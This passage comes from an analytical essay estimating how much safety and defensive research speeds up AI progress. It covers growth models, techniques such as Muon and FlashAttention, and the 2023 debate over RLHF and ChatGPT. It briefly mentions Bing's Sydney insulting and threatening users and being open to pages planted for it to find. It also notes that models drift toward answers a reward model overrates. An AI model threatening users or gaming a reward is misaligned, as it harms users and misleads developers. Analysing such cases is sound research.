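He also replied more generally that if capabilities grow exponentially, thinking about compounding adds nothing. It is enough to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain, because everything later will happen that much sooner.

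The mathematics bears him out. Let C be the level of capabilities and g its growth rate, so that dC/dt = gC and C = C₀ × e^(gt). If a project raises C by a fraction j, the field reaches any later level earlier by

ln(1 + j) ÷ g.

The later level does not appear in this expression, so the time saved is the same for every later level. Suppose capabilities double every year on some scale and a project raises them by 1 percent, from 100 to 101. Five years later they stand at 3,232 instead of 3,200. The gap has grown from 1 point to 32, which is the compounding the post describes. But the field is still 5.2 days ahead, as it was at the start, because it now gains 32 points in the time it once took to gain one.

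The result also holds for curves that aren't exponential, as long as the speed of progress depends only on the current level. A project that raises the level moves the field to a point it would have reached a little later. From there, the field goes through the same stages at the same speeds, always ahead by the same interval. Compounding would not matter even if growth were hyperbolic, though one commenter suggested it might. Hyperbolic growth is so fast that capabilities would head toward infinity by a fixed date, and a gain worth five days would bring that date forward by five days.

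This also applies when AI systems speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and they think it is rising. If it passed the threshold, an earlier gain of five days would still be five days, but more progress would happen in that time. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation of AI research, if returns stayed at the estimated level and no other bottleneck appeared. The project's 1.75 hours would then contain as much progress as 17.5 hours do today. People who care about the gap between two competitors on a given date might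 reasonably worry about that, but it does not leave society with less time to prepare.

### When investment has its own schedule

A project's lead shrinks over time if spending grows regardless of what the project achieves. Suppose a project moves the field ahead by 1.75 hours at today's spending. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments both triple each year, so after three years the field has 27 times the resources. With λ = 1, the field could then make the same advance in about four minutes (1.75 hours ÷ 27), so the project brings later capabilities forward by only that much. With λ = 0.5, the lead starts at 53 minutes and shrinks to ten.

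In this case, early gains fade instead of compounding. This can happen even if capabilities don't visibly speed up, because new ideas may become harder to find as fast as resources grow.

A project's lead probably fades in part. The commenter who estimated the 10 percent multiplier argued that making AI look one year more advanced might bring later milestones forward by only half a year. Producing chips, building data centers and training engineers all take time, and better AI can speed them up only so much. A project that improves algorithms leaves these constraints in place, so they still limit progress to some extent. The commenter also guessed that capabilities research accounted for less than 30 percent of what shortens the time to advanced AI. On that guess, the original 1.75 hours would be about half an hour.

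Another participant, from the research group AI Impacts, had looked for this kind of fading in data on past technologies. The group found no sign that progress slowed after large advances, which fits a lasting lead better than a fading one. The participant described the work as very preliminary, with a small data set and no rigorous statistics.

The gain can also increase investment, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. If investors and customers respond to a level of capabilities just as they would have if it had arrived a little later, the lead stays the same, for the reason Shah gave. If they take time to respond, the lead shrinks. It grows only if the project attracts money that the same level of capabilities would not otherwise have attracted.

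In the 2023 exchange, the post's author gave such an example. A discovery brings an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20 percent a year, so after ten years it is worth much more than if the discovery had come later. Shah asked why anyone would measure the effect in dollars, and why the discovery would be worth the same amount whenever it came.

In the example, adding $2 billion to $50 billion of spending is a 4 percent increase, which saves about two weeks in the first year with λ = 1. If total spending and the additional money both grow by 20 percent a year, the lead grows to about nine weeks after ten years. It can never exceed eleven weeks, the time $50 billion takes to grow to $52 billion at that rate. Nearly all of this effect comes from the $2 billion, not the project's own budget. To have the same effect, a $10 million project would have to attract 200 times its budget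 in money that would not otherwise have gone to AI research.

The author's better reply was that people who make a discovery cannot see the rest of the curve, so an action that looks small to them may turn out to have been large. That is true, and it is a reason to be unsure about the multiplier, but it doesn't mean that a correctly measured small gain will become a large one.

### Many negligible projects

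Another, simpler objection in the post is that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution to capabilities as too small to matter, the contributions "would quickly add up." The same goes for defensive projects. In the model, a $10 million project brings capabilities forward by only 1.75 hours, but a hundred of them, costing $1 billion, bring them forward by 7.3 days. If ten funders each supported a hundred such projects, their combined $10 billion would be 20 percent of research spending and would bring capabilities forward by 73 days with λ = 1, or about 35 with λ = 0.5.

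The commenter's figures allow a similar estimate for safety research as a whole. The commenter guessed that people working on existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe, made up between 1 and 10 percent of AI researchers. Assuming no diminishing returns, each year of their work would bring capabilities forward by between 9 hours and 3.65 days with a multiplier of 10 percent, and by between 3.65 days and five weeks with a multiplier of 1. With a multiplier of 10, the upper estimate is a full year, which is hard to believe because it would mean that safety researchers were responsible for half of all progress in AI, but even the lower estimate is five weeks.

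The benefits of a hundred projects add up as well as the harms. The commenter assumed that speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. Multiplying the field's share of researchers by the 10 percent multiplier and then by ten puts the harm at between 1 and 10 percent of the benefit. After further corrections, the commenter settled on about 1 percent. The commenter also expected that avoiding every topic with side effects would set back safety research. Giving up 30 percent of the possible topics would be at least two to four times as bad as a 30 percent cut in output, partly because more people would crowd into the remaining topics.

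If every project in a portfolio does more good than harm, the portfolio does too, as long as the harm grows in proportion to the time lost. The objection is strongest against funders who skip this comparison, round each project's harm down to zero and never look at the total. Judging grants individually also makes it easy to miss a repeated error. Suppose a funder thinks the multiplier is 1 when it is really 10. For one $10 million project, the funder underestimates the time lost by less than 16 hours. Across a hundred such projects, the same mistake adds up to more than two months, and it may well be repeated, since the same staff with the same assumptions will have approved them all. One funder's total also leaves out the grants that other funders justify in the same way, so the estimate should start from what all funders together are likely to spend.

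## Can a cheap technique matter far more than its budget suggests?

A cheap technique can matter far more than its budget suggests, because other developers can copy it for almost nothing. Suppose a $10 million defensive project finds a method that makes AI research 1 percent cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $40 billion a year on research compute, so the method would save them about $400 million a year, forty times the project's budget. Higher spending by the labs makes the project's share of the total smaller, but it also increases what they save by copying the method.

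A few ideas produce most of the gain, so averages hide the possibility that a cheap technique matters far more than its budget suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which changes made language models more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Two changes produced 88 percent of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain it could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale because such gains multiply. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

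Neither the Transformer nor the Chinchilla rule came from a small outside project, but their costs differed greatly. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and training their best translation model took three and a half days on eight chips, which would cost roughly $1,000 to rent. The Chinchilla rule took DeepMind more than 400 training runs. Smaller teams have also produced techniques that spread widely.

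### Muon

While a neural network trains, a procedure called an optimizer determines how to change the network's parameters after each batch of data. The standard optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. It starts from a running average of recent updates, M, which mathematicians can factor as

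M = U S Vᵀ.

U and V hold a set of directions, and S holds the strength of the update in each one. In language models, the update is usually much stronger in a few directions than in the rest. Muon drops S and applies UVᵀ, so every direction gets equal strength. Jordan suspected that the weak directions matter for learning even though ordinary updates barely change the weights along them.

Computing the exact factors at every step would be far too slow. Muon instead scales M down to a standard size, calls the result X, and repeats one calculation five times:

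X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X,

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The strengths come out only roughly equal, which turns out to be good enough. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly, and it adds less than 1 percent to the arithmetic of training.

Jordan tested Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition he had founded. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Switching from AdamW to Muon made training 35 percent faster. In a larger test on eight chips, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached its target in 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW. At $2 per chip-hour, the Muon run cost $160.

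The labor cost more. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two prolific speedrun contributors and estimated that a 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. At that rate, a 35 percent gain would cost about $75,000. The estimate is very uncertain, and it describes later and mostly smaller improvements.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, scaled Muon up in early 2025. Its engineers rescaled the updates so developers could keep settings already tuned for AdamW, and reported matching AdamW's results with about half the computation. Moonshot then used Muon to train its trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and Z.ai used it for GLM-4.5. PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, now offers both Jordan's version and Moonshot's. American frontier labs rarely disclose their optimizers, so outsiders don't know how widely they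 use Muon.

### FlashAttention

A Transformer processes a passage of n tokens (words or parts of words) by comparing every token with every other, a step called attention that produces an n × n table of scores. Standard programs wrote this table to the chip's main memory and read it back, so the chip spent much of its time waiting for data. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, divided the table into blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory. Their program, FlashAttention, processes the blocks one at a time and keeps running totals, so it never stores the full table. The output is the same, but memory use grows in proportion to n instead of n².

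FlashAttention's measured speedup depended on the software it was compared with. Dao's team used it to train GPT-2 about three times as fast as a popular existing program could. They trained BERT, another language model, 15 percent faster than the record from an industry contest, where engineers had already optimized their software. Training a medium-sized GPT-2 with FlashAttention took about a week on eight chips, or a few thousand dollars of computing. PyTorch added the method the following year, making it available to nearly every developer.

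The technique's effect on AI as a whole is harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues left it out of their totals because it saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the same researchers, estimates that all such improvements together cut the cost of training a GPT-2-style model by a factor of about 2.25 between 2019 and 2024. The underlying prices are so uncertain that the true factor could be close to 1. The author also considered these methods valuable mainly because they let developers train much larger models that would otherwise be impractical, a benefit that a percentage speedup does not capture.

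### "Let's think step by step"

In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to questions they gave a version of GPT-3. This raised the model's accuracy on a test of school math problems from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. The experiment used an existing model without further training, and anyone could repeat it by adding the same five words to a prompt.

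The sentence would matter far more if it led to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to these models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing power for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

The evidence for that connection is weak. The sentence prompts a model to use an ability it already has, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train o1 to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that within the same few months developers also used more reinforcement learning and gave models more computing power to answer with.

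Labs were also already interested in written-out reasoning. The math problems in Kojima's test came from a 2021 OpenAI dataset that included worked solutions for models to learn from. Google researchers had published a similar prompting method, which used worked examples, four months before Kojima's. His paper made the effect very cheap to demonstrate and probably encouraged others to study it, but reasoning models probably would not have arrived much later without it.

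### Hyena and interpretability

Critics who worry that safety research speeds up AI often cite human feedback, which has a longer history, but some also cite Hyena, a design that reportedly grew out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Michael Poli and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FlashAttention, published it in 2023. Hyena replaces attention with long convolutions, which combine each token with earlier ones in a learned weighted sum, and gates, which use the text's content to control what passes through. For a text of n tokens, the computation grows roughly in proportion to n log n, compared with n² for attention.

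The Hyena team ran most of its experiments on models small enough to train for a few hundred dollars. On passages of about 2,000 tokens, Hyena matched a Transformer's quality with 20 percent less training compute. At 64,000 tokens, it ran about 100 times as fast as well-optimized attention.

The link to interpretability is real but weak. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. The Hyena paper used small tests of this kind of recall to see where designs without attention failed, and it credited interpretability benchmarks with informing the design. But the convolutions and gates came from other research on processing long sequences. Machine learning researchers had also been using recall tests since at least 2016, so Hyena's designers could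 have managed without the interpretability work.

Hyena has not replaced attention in the leading general models, as far as their developers have disclosed. Its most important known use is in biology, where the Arc Institute's DNA model, Evo 2, uses a descendant of Hyena that suits very long genetic sequences. If interpretability deserves some credit for Hyena, it has so far mostly contributed to a specialized capability.

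### Do the gains survive at scale?

Small teams measure their techniques on small models, and the gains often shrink when a lab adds them to a large one. One reason is that techniques overlap. Gundlach and colleagues removed components from a small Transformer one at a time and found that most improved efficiency by a factor of less than two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total improvement of 21.7 times over an LSTM, but they measured 7.9 times when they tested everything together. A frontier lab's training system already contains many such improvements, some of them secret, so an outsider's technique will probably add less there than in the outsider's own test.

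Model size matters as well. A Stanford team led by Kaiyue Wen tuned AdamW as carefully as the optimizers it was compared with. The team reported in 2025 that Muon and similar optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Moonshot reported a factor of two, and the two results remain hard to reconcile. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found that speedrun techniques as a group gave similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, slightly larger in the smaller model. Jordan has said some of these techniques are unlikely to work in much larger models.

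A few techniques help more at larger scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9 times to 29 times as Gundlach and colleagues raised the quality they required, and they extrapolated it to 352 times at the scale of 2023's large models. That is a long extrapolation, since their models had no more than 29 million parameters. Cunningham and colleagues accept the general finding and illustrate it with an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further benefit until developers have enough computing power to use them.

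A small project's gains are likely to look better than they are, but it could also publish a modest-looking method without realizing that the method becomes much more valuable in a large model. Only a well-funded developer could find that out. Even then, most of the benefit would go to the developers with the largest computing budgets, which are the labs whose progress worries the critics most.

### The failures nobody remembers

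Muon and FlashAttention are famous because they worked. Researchers have claimed that many other optimizers beat AdamW, often by wide margins, but developers have adopted very few. A common reason is that researchers tune their own optimizer more carefully than AdamW, so the advantage disappears in a fair comparison.

The speedrun avoids this problem because anyone who can tune the older method better can take the record back. METR (2026) classified the competition's first 77 records, from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of earlier work contributed 3.0, and ideas invented for the competition contributed only 1.6. Jordan measured a factor of about 1.35 from Muon, the one breakthrough METR names,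 so all the other inventions together contributed a factor of less than 1.2.

These numbers support the worry about copying, since most of the progress came from copied ideas. They also show how rarely a new idea spreads beyond where it began. The 77 records include one breakthrough, or 1.3 percent, and that count leaves out failed attempts. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

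AI agents also rarely succeed, but they can make more attempts. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that worked on the optimizer for two weeks in May. They did about 10,000 runs and used around 14,000 chip-hours, worth perhaps $42,000 at $3 an hour. The best result cut training steps by 2 percent, from 2,990 to 2,930. A defensive team that isn't looking for better training methods will make far fewer attempts, possibly none.

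### How soon would others have found it?

A successful technique speeds up AI only until somebody else would have found it, and that date is hard to guess. The idea behind Muon, for example, went largely unused for nine years before several people came close to it within a few months. David Carlson and colleagues published a related way of evening out updates in 2015, using a slower calculation. In 2022, Mark Tuddenham and colleagues combined the idea with momentum, the running average that Muon also uses, but a well-tuned older method did better in their tests and few people followed up. In 2024, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse recommended the fast calculation that Muon uses, and Bernstein had been posting about a closely related method for several months before Muon appeared.

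Others were also close to FlashAttention. About five months earlier, two Google researchers had published a way to compute exact attention with much less memory, though without FlashAttention's large gain in speed. So for work done mainly by people, a delay of several months seems a reasonable guess when others are already working on similar ideas, but a neglected idea could wait for years.

AI is probably shortening these delays. In a later test by Prime Intellect, agents started from a version of the speedrun that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82 percent of the gap. Some of its improvements may have come from its training data rather than from rediscovery, because people had already published many of the ideas. METR warns about this kind of contamination in speedrun results.

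The best evidence from inside a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal performance and computing data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other labs' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

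Public evidence is less clear. IFP pointed out that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes much of the difference to unreleased models, which outside testers cannot measure.

METR's overall figure does not separate discovering ideas from adopting ideas that others have published, but speeding up each one changes a small project's effect differently. Suppose a lab would need r days to discover a technique itself and u days to test and adopt it. If a small project publishes the technique today, the lab will be using it after u days instead of r + u, which is r days sooner however long adoption takes. Faster discovery at the lab therefore reduces the project's effect, while faster adoption mainly makes the lab more likely to try the technique at all.

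AI assistance very likely speeds up discovery. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that to double overall progress, Anthropic would have to find algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast, because growing computing power also contributes. If the same speedup applied to rediscovery, a technique the lab would once have found in 90 days would now take 30 to 45.

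The evidence on adoption is more direct but older. Of the 77 speedrun records, four are credited to an AI agent and a person, and all four imported or adapted existing ideas. METR cautions that four cases are too few to show that agents are worse at inventing. Still, agents can apply a published method to existing code, and a lab with thousands of them could test the method from almost every promising paper on a small model.

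For large models, however, METR observes that developers may learn whether a pretraining method works at the frontier only after spending millions of dollars on computing. Cotra estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, while the computing power for their experiments has grown much less. Outside ideas compete for that computing power with a growing number of the lab's own. AI could therefore make a lab more likely to try a technique on a small scale without making the technique more likely to end up in a frontier model.

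Anthropic's redactions to METR's report removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers," so it evidently believes that knowledge alone, without more chips or staff, can speed up a competitor. But because labs keep such information secret, a lab may already be using a technique when an outsider publishes it, in which case only the other labs gain.

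### Adding a second term

The proportional model counts a project's share of research spending. A second term can stand for the chance of a technique that spreads:

time saved ≈ m × λ × s years + p × D.

Here p is the probability that the project produces a widely adopted technique, and D is the number of days by which that technique brings capabilities forward. With p = 1 percent and D = 30 days, the second term is 0.3 days, or 7.2 hours. This is about four times the 1.75 hours estimated from budget share alone for a $10 million project, and about twenty times the 21 minutes for a $2 million grant.

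Both values are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or D for defensive projects. But it is possible to say what a D of 30 days would require. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and the computing power behind notable models grows 4.1 times a year, a figure Gundlach and colleagues cite, then the two together grow about 12-fold. A technique that improves efficiency by a factor f is then worth

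365 × ln(f) ÷ ln(12.3) days.

Thirty days of progress corresponds to a 23 percent efficiency improvement across all frontier training. Muon is worth 14 days if it improves efficiency by 10 percent in large models, and 101 days if Moonshot's factor of two holds everywhere. A method that improves only one stage of training would be worth fewer days. All of these values would be about half as large if progress has really doubled in speed.

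D also cannot exceed the time others would have needed to find the technique. If a rival would have published it ten days later, D is at most ten days, however good the technique is. After that date most of the lead disappears, leaving only the benefit of the work the rival didn't have to do.

| Chance of a widely adopted technique (p) | D = 10 days | D = 30 days | D = 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
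| 0.01% | 1.4 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 0.1% | 14 minutes | 43 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 2.4 hours | 7.2 hours | 1 day |
| 10% | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days |

One percent is probably too high for an average project. The world's $50 billion of research spending would pay for 5,000 projects of $10 million. If each had a 1 percent chance of bringing capabilities forward by 30 days, they would produce 50 such techniques and 1,500 days of progress in a year, about four times the field's actual progress. Giving a $10 million defensive project these odds means assuming that its money is about four times as productive as the average research dollar. For the $2 million grant, the assumed factor is about twenty.

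The check also shows that the two terms can count breakthroughs twice. The field's past progress includes its breakthroughs, so the first term already contains an average project's chance of making one. To avoid double counting, a funder should either use the second term only for the part of the project's chance that exceeds the average, or set m to cover only the project's routine work. Rare breakthroughs do not by themselves make the average wrong, but they do mean that most projects contribute less than the average and a few contribute far more.

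Some teams have better odds than others. Several people worked on both FlashAttention and Hyena, which would be very unlikely if every project had an equal chance. The hospital team mostly adapts an existing model to old medical devices, so a chance of one in 10,000 may be too high, and with a D of 30 days it would add about four minutes to the estimate. If the team instead tried to invent a general method for keeping agents reliable over long tasks, 1 percent would be a defensible guess, and the possibility of success would then matter far more than the size of the grant.

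## Did safety research on human feedback speed up AI?

Safety research on human feedback probably sped up AI, but estimates of how much range from a few days to two months or more. Safety researchers at OpenAI led the early work on training AI systems from people's judgments. OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 drew enormous attention and investment to AI. This is a hard case for the small-share claim, because a few researchers with a tiny part of the world's AI budget developed a method used in the most successful AI product of its time.

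### How the method works

*InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, summarizes the three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the first, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them.

In the second stage, people compare different answers to the same request, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

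P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent.

In the third stage, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model strays far from its supervised version, because otherwise it tends to produce bad answers that the reward model scores highly. The method is affordable because the reward model can score millions of examples after people have judged only thousands.

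*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used the approach to train AI to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched two short clips at a time and chose the better one. Five thousand of these choices took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Learning from preferences was an older idea, and the paper cites a formal framework for it from 2012. But most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical.

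Applying the method to language took longer. An early prototype in 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher, started a larger team, which had to build a lot of software for working with large models before finishing its first project in 2019. Christiano then led the team until he left at the start of 2021.

The best-known result came a year later, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had put through all three stages. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

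At equal size, people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. In the formula above, these percentages correspond to leads of 1.7 and 0.9 points, so a better prompt removed about half of InstructGPT's lead. The supervised and reinforcement learning stages together account for the rest.

### The 2023 dispute

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important commercially and that imitation worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by this. He considered human feedback the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment,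 and credited most of that effect to human feedback.

Christiano first called the figure unreasonable. He argued that OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and the Transformer had also affected investment, and that giving each of them credit on this scale would add up to far more than the variation in investment to be explained. Another commenter answered that such effects can add up to more than the total. For example, they said, if a company needed both of its founders to exist, each founder is responsible for all of it.

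Habryka explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, thought it could vary by about half from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to the success of particular products. Product success therefore accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of that amount.

Christiano hadn't realized that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. He said he would probably be happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He also withdrew part of his objection, because variances, not effects, add up to 100 percent. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion.

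After mostly settling the dollar figure, Christiano and Habryka estimated how much time ChatGPT's release had taken off the path to advanced AI. Christiano thought a 2 to 5 percent increase in AI investment lasting one year would bring advanced AI forward by less than a week. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly toward AGI, which he thought made it three to five times as harmful as average AI investment. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

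| Question | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| How much investment did ChatGPT add? | About $10 billion | Probably accepts $10 billion, or 2 to 5 percent of the total |
| How much sooner will advanced AI arrive because of ChatGPT's release? | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from human feedback? | At least half | Little, since supervised training would have had a very similar effect |
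| Would others have developed the method? | Not soon | Yes, once it mattered commercially |

The first two rows are about ChatGPT, and the last two are for estimating how much of its effect to attribute to safety research. If human feedback accounted for half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks and nobody else would have developed it in time, the research brought advanced AI forward by 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano later made a "wild guess" that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. His two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

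The total for AI investment is the weakest number in the exchange. One commenter thought it was much too high and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in 2023. Ten billion dollars would then matter more, because it would be 20 percent of the total and would save about ten weeks in a year if progress rose in proportion to spending. But the $10 billion figure would also be less believable, because Habryka's own method would leave only about $12.5 billion of variation for all products to explain, and ChatGPT would have to account for 80 percent of it.

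Christiano suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He thought the public would have discovered how good language models were no later than the release of GPT-4, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Bringing a 2 to 5 percent increase in investment forward by 15 weeks saves only two to five days. This assumes that, without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have come out on the same date and caused the same excitement, which is far from certain.

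### Would supervised training have worked as well?

Two OpenAI models allow a fairly direct comparison. The company trained text-davinci-002 with supervised methods and text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement. One commenter found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better, while another considered ChatGPT roughly equal to 003 but more annoying.

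The comparison has two flaws. OpenAI may also have changed other things, such as the data for the underlying model. And 002 had already learned to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. The comparison therefore tests reinforcement learning but omits much of the value of collecting human judgments, which the safety researchers had also promoted.

Average quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. Several commenters thought human feedback mattered more for preventing terrible answers than for producing good ones, and a large company may refuse to release a chatbot because of its worst answers.

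Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to illustrate this in February 2023, when it insulted and threatened users. Habryka thought Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, though this was an outsider's guess, and he called the result "economically unviable." One commenter replied that Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that 002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of those had used the method either. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant pages for it to find. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained skeptical.

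In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues against Christiano by citing the finding that InstructGPT outperformed a model a hundred times its size. Ngo describes the larger model as having received supervised fine-tuning, but it was the original GPT-3. The comparison therefore shows that all the training stages together were very valuable. It doesn't test Christiano's claim that the supervised stage alone could have produced most of the benefit.

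Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also cautioned that InstructGPT was trained on the preferences of the same group of people who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues, however, found similar preferences among people who had supplied no training data. Ngo later acknowledged that correcting for this overlap between trainers and judges could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure.

ChatGPT could probably have impressed the public without reinforcement learning, but it would have been harder to control, and OpenAI might have released it later or more cautiously. Habryka's estimate of "at least half" looks high for the reinforcement learning stage alone, but is easier to defend for all the human feedback teams' work, including the ratings and written examples.

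### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano argued that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, would obviously have tried this method or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety too, and might have avoided the work if someone had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. He also wrote that Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had started training models this way.

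He overlooked DeepMind, which had presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, two months before ChatGPT. But Ngo recounts that Sparrow was led by Geoffrey Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, recalled expecting the method to fail because it seemed too easy, and concluded afterward that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." DeepMind might have taken much longer to build one without Irving.

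Teams at the three labs shared people, ideas and a concern about safety, so their work is not three independent pieces of evidence that the method was inevitable. Ngo calls the result a "colossal coordination failure" because researchers at each lab could say that others would do the work anyway, and those others were safety researchers making the same argument.

Suppose three teams are developing the same method and would finish a month apart. Individually, the fastest team speeds up the method by only a month, and the other two don't speed it up at all. But if all three stopped, the delay would last until somebody outside the group had the idea, perhaps years later. A funder estimating the effect of one grant can count the other two teams as replacements, unless its policy also influences those teams.

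Outsiders quickly took up training on human feedback once its value was clear. In 2023 researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model from comparisons without training a separate reward model, and *InstructionCP* describes two later alternatives. This is good evidence that the method would not have stayed neglected after a successful product, but weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had built that product.

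A popular argument for the third premise is that companies would already be doing safety work if it advanced capabilities so well. Habryka recalled Christiano and others using this argument before ChatGPT to claim that human feedback was unlikely to be a commercial bottleneck, though he warned that he might be misremembering. Christiano said he had always expected companies to adopt the method when it became valuable. Whichever account is right, most companies ignored the method for years and then needed it within months, so their earlier lack of interest was a poor guide to its value.

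### What later events add

Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50 percent when analysts reported that the product had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. Investment has since grown so much that Anthropic alone spends $10 billion a quarter on computing. The original estimate now looks small, but the growth alone doesn't show how much of it ChatGPT caused, because revenue from coding tools and improvements in the models would have attracted money in any case.

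Reinforcement learning has also become much more important since 2023, mostly in a different form, with reasoning models learning largely from tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers or programs with tests. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way in early 2025, and used reward models based on preferences mainly to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. Anthropic had already replaced many human judgments with an AI system's in 2022. Christiano had expected that AI might eventually predict people's preferences well enough to make new human data unnecessary.

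Research on human feedback contributed indirectly to reasoning models by giving labs the software and experience to run reinforcement learning on large language models. But the algorithms came from general research on games and robots, and labs with many reinforcement learning specialists would have had strong reasons to try them on language even without that work. If the research on human feedback brought reasoning models forward by even a month, Christiano's estimate of a few days is too low.

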